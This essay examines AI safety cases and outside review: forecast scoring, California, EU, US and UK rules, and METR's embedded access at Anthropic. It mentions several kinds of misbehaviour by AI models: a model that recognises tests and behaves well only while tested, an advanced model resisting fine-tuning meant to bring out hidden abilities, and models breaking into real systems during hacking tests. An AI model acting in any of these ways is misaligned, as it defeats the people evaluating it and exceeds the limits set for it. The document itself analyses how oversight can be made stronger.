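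*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they really believe. But a company also cares about getting its model released. If its staff believe 80% and it publishes 95%, its expected score is only 0.0225 points worse, which is trivial compared with the benefit of releasing a valuable model. Scoring would deter a company from exaggerating only if a bad record had consequences, such as stricter tests for its next model. Nobody seems to have published a safety case with scored forecasts yet, although the forecasts themselves would take few resources to make.

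### What a better format cannot supply

None of these changes can replace missing science. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dangerous model would recognise a set of tests and behave well throughout, and that it would otherwise fail. If a safe model always passes, a pass is only 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.80) as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Running more tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises those too. The problem can be raised in a counter-case and recorded in a list of defeaters, but the 80% is invented, and a developer who doesn't know how to detect such behaviour can't supply a much better number.

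Developers can avoid some of the problem by arguing that the model is unable to do harm, and by using fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. Clymer and colleagues think such arguments can be very strong for weak models, but they say that researchers don't understand well when fine-tuning works, and that a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. They expect these arguments to fail anyway for AI that could do half of all intellectual work, because it would probably have some dangerous abilities.

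In one analogy, the AI is a robber who might steal a diamond. Once the robber is no longer an infant, too young to steal, the diamond's owner has to argue that the robber is in jail, that the robber doesn't steal, or that a trustworthy security chief has vouched for the diamond's safety. A model that behaves differently in tests most weakens the argument that the robber doesn't steal.

The reworded claim about the coding agent is a jail-type argument. The outside team writes the sabotage, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves when it knows it is being tested. But the argument assumes that the team is at least as inventive as the agent. That is plausible for a weak agent, but nobody yet knows how to show it for an agent that programs better than the team does.

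## Changes to who reviews, with what access and power

A company could write its safety case as the reformers want and then approve the case itself. An outside reviewer can catch a bad case only with access to the evidence behind it, the competence to recognise flaws, and enough time to find them before the decision. The reviewer also has to be independent enough to report those flaws, and someone has to have the power to refuse the case because of them.

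Reviewers have to notice a flaw, report it and get the company to act, and strength at one step doesn't make up for weakness at another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers notice a serious flaw in 80% of bad safety cases, report 90% of the flaws they notice, and get the company to change its plans after half of those reports. A bad case then has consequences 36% of the time. If better access raised the 80% to 95%, the total would rise only to 43%. If a regulator instead refused the case after 95% of reports, the total would rise to 68%. AI companies have recently given reviewers much more access, and governments have required more disclosure, but few people outside a company have the power to refuse a safety case.

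### What California makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

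Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

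Outsiders can use these disclosures to check whether a company has a framework and has followed it, and sometimes whether a statement was false. It is much harder to tell whether the risk is low, because SB 53 requires neither an outside audit nor state approval before a release. Singer and colleagues themselves say California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

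The law also gives companies the same reason to promise little that British offshore operators have. HSE can reject an operator's procedure for falling short of good practice, but no Californian official can reject a framework for being too weak if it covers the required topics. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the list Mowshowitz reproduces, the critic complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But Anthropic later shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

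### What Europe's regulator can read

The European Union comes closer to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it meets them by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the European market. In the report, the developer must justify its judgment that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, which are similar to the defeaters in a safety case.

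The AI Office gets the report without the company's redactions, while the public may get only a summary. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for a company that has looked for such evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means the least familiar dangers may get the least outside scrutiny.

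A developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its report. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can therefore act against a bad argument after a release, when millions of people may already depend on the model, but no routine step requires it to approve or reject the argument.

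### Auditors by the end of December

The newest American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

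The words "auditors or evaluators" also cover different jobs. An auditor usually checks whether a company did what a standard requires, while an evaluator tries to find out what a model can do. An auditor could review a company's paperwork thoroughly without any outsider having tested its monitors. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives an auditor who finds something wrong no new legal power to stop a release.

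| Arrangement | Who examines the company's safety claims | What they can do about a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | State officials and the public, mostly from published summaries | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office, from the full model report | The Commission can demand changes, fine the developer or require withdrawal |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Depends on the company's agreement with them |
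| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | METR staff inside the company | Publish their disagreement |

### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain, which made safety cases famous, has no such law for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
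2. The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. There are too few controls on training, internal use and containment before release.
5. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that a developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.
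9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee recommends action on each of them. The AI Security Institute currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and that no action is required if the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

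A safety case works as a check only if developers must submit evidence before release, independent verifiers test it, and someone has the power to stop deployment. If Parliament required only the evidence, developers could submit documents that nobody tested. If verifiers had no power to stop deployment, a model could be released even after they found that its documents were wrong. A regulator that could stop a release but had no definition of acceptable risk would struggle to explain why one model passed and another didn't. The committee wants the government to make the final decision about which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for it. AI companies now mostly make that decision themselves.

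It argues that one law would not be enough. Its five approaches are targeted regulation of known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, making it a crime to misuse models for harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm sounds much like goal-setting regulation, and a safety case would be an obvious way for a developer to show it had met that duty.

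These powers could have limited effect because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a dangerous model off its own market but could not stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training or using it. The committee is collecting evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention in 2027. A British body would also have to hold the powers, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to the Commons report is due in January 2027.

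### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

While governments decide what to require, Anthropic has voluntarily given outsiders much more access. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

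Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and Anthropic thinks architectural details would do a lot of damage if they leaked but are seldom needed to judge risk. Staff can get approval to share these details when they do matter. The six are separated from the rest of METR to keep other organisations from learning Anthropic's secrets through the arrangement.

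Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic chooses to show them and need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information. METR is in the top tier, with broader access and similar publication rights. It can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage contains information it may remove. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

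This is a large improvement on a review that relies only on the company's own report. METR staff can watch training and see how safeguards work in practice, something that six readers of Google DeepMind's published argument could not do. This access also lets the staff find things that nobody thought to put in the report.

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what this can achieve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than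 two". Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the ways a model can count as "highly capable", and someone with only the public report could not have known how close the company thought it was to that point.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers got the estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up and much of the benchmark analysis, but not enough to check the conclusion.

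The chair of the Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later, the company replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic again argued that the material could speed up other developers. But the committee's members are MPs, not rival developers, and the reply didn't offer them a way to see the material in confidence.

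### Whether METR can be a check

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no and calls the comparison badly misleading. Gyges wrote it a month before Anthropic published its terms, but most of the argument doesn't depend on them.

Gyges's main objection is that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges also traces links through donors. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's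 former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient funded.

METR takes no cash from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are still a form of dependence. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

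METR describes its role more modestly than the comparison with banks suggests. It has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, it said its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. METR discloses that companies give it access and tokens. According to Bot Mutiny, it also disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

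METR's published work is some evidence against the claim of capture. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called the company's reasoning inadequate or suggested that its models had already crossed a warning threshold. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time, and a friendly reviewer might well criticise the methods while accepting the result. In a May review, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release. A stronger test will come when METR thinks a risk is unacceptable and Anthropic wants to go ahead.

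The lack of authority seems to be the most serious of these objections, though Gyges treats it as the least. Anthropic could deal with friendships and donors by choosing different evaluators, but anyone it invited would still lack authority. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through METR's work at Anthropic, the company also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a bank supervisor would not have had to accept it.

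Replacing METR wouldn't remove the financial dependence either. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but would prefer that a pooled fund or governments pay evaluators. 春夏冬 reports that neither source of funding yet exists for this purpose. A pooled fund would help most if a company couldn't reduce its contribution after a bad review.

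### Few reviewers and little time

Independent people with the right skills are hard to find. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors support a lot of AI safety work. Governments draw on the same small group. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the British AI Security Institute, so a regulator could end up relying on an evaluator that relies on the companies. People also move between these jobs. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one now works at the California office that receives companies' safety reports, another works at Anthropic, and a third is an adviser at OpenAI.

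The movement of staff between AI companies and regulators has some benefit, since a regulator needs people who know how these companies work. But an official who hopes to join an AI company in two years has a reason not to make enemies there. Governments could reduce the problem by paying technical staff far more and making them wait before they join a company they have reviewed. Both measures cost money, and a long wait would deter some good candidates.

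Reviewers also have little time. METR's team at Anthropic spent about six person-months, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case spent about four person-months over three months. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, spent two months reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report. In that time it received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. It published its review in July.

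AI companies don't wait that long. METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, and by 9 June it had published a check on a more capable model, Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what it could do, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

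The main obstacle is the time a review takes, not the number of people it needs. Suppose five companies each release an important model every two months, and every release gets a review of six person-months. That makes 30 reviews a year, or work for 15 full-time people. The industry could easily pay for that many, if it could find them. But an 11-week review will finish about two weeks after the next model has come out. Adding people shortens it only by a limited amount, because they have to learn how the company works and wait for answers to their questions.

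Embedded access is most useful here. A team that already knows the company's systems can start before a model is finished and focus on what has changed since the previous model. A regulator could also match the depth of a review to the size of the change, spending a few days on a minor update and doing a full review when a model gains new abilities or access.

Companies will object that any wait deprives users of a better model and lets competitors get ahead. The objection about competitors is much weaker if the law makes every company wait. Users do lose something by waiting, but that loss has to be weighed against a harm that may be irreversible. A wait before release also doesn't cover a model that staff are already using inside the company, which is why the Commons committee lists internal use as a separate gap.

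### Who gets to see the secrets

Some secrecy is compatible with effective review. British offshore operators keep their safety cases confidential, but HSE reads them and can refuse to accept them. The EU's AI Office can read a model report that the public can't. METR sees nearly everything at Anthropic but can't reject what it reviews. Customers, voters and MPs, who might put pressure on the company, can't see the evidence.

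A government could fix this by giving a regulator the unredacted report and the power to act on it. It could also have an arbitrator, rather than the company, settle disputes about redactions. The arbitrator could read the disputed passage and decide whether publishing it would help a competitor. If not, METR could publish it. Anthropic would lose little from this if its redactions are as justified as it believes.

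Cotra is more worried about how much anyone can learn from evidence that only a few people see. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If companies and auditors choose the methods in private, other researchers can't find their mistakes or work out better standards. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found similar doubts about the field's science and independence.

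These are good reasons not to rely on inspectors with a general power to decide whether a frontier model is safe, but weaker reasons to give inspectors no power at all, because some failures take little judgement to recognise. A law could let a regulator refuse a safety case if it doesn't define the harm it is about, if the developer won't let an outside team test the monitors, or if it relies on a control nobody has checked.

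The same approach would work before a test as well as a release. A rule could forbid companies from testing a model's hacking skills until an outsider had tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the test environment. That check would have stopped all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, and the inspector would not have needed to judge whether the models were misaligned.
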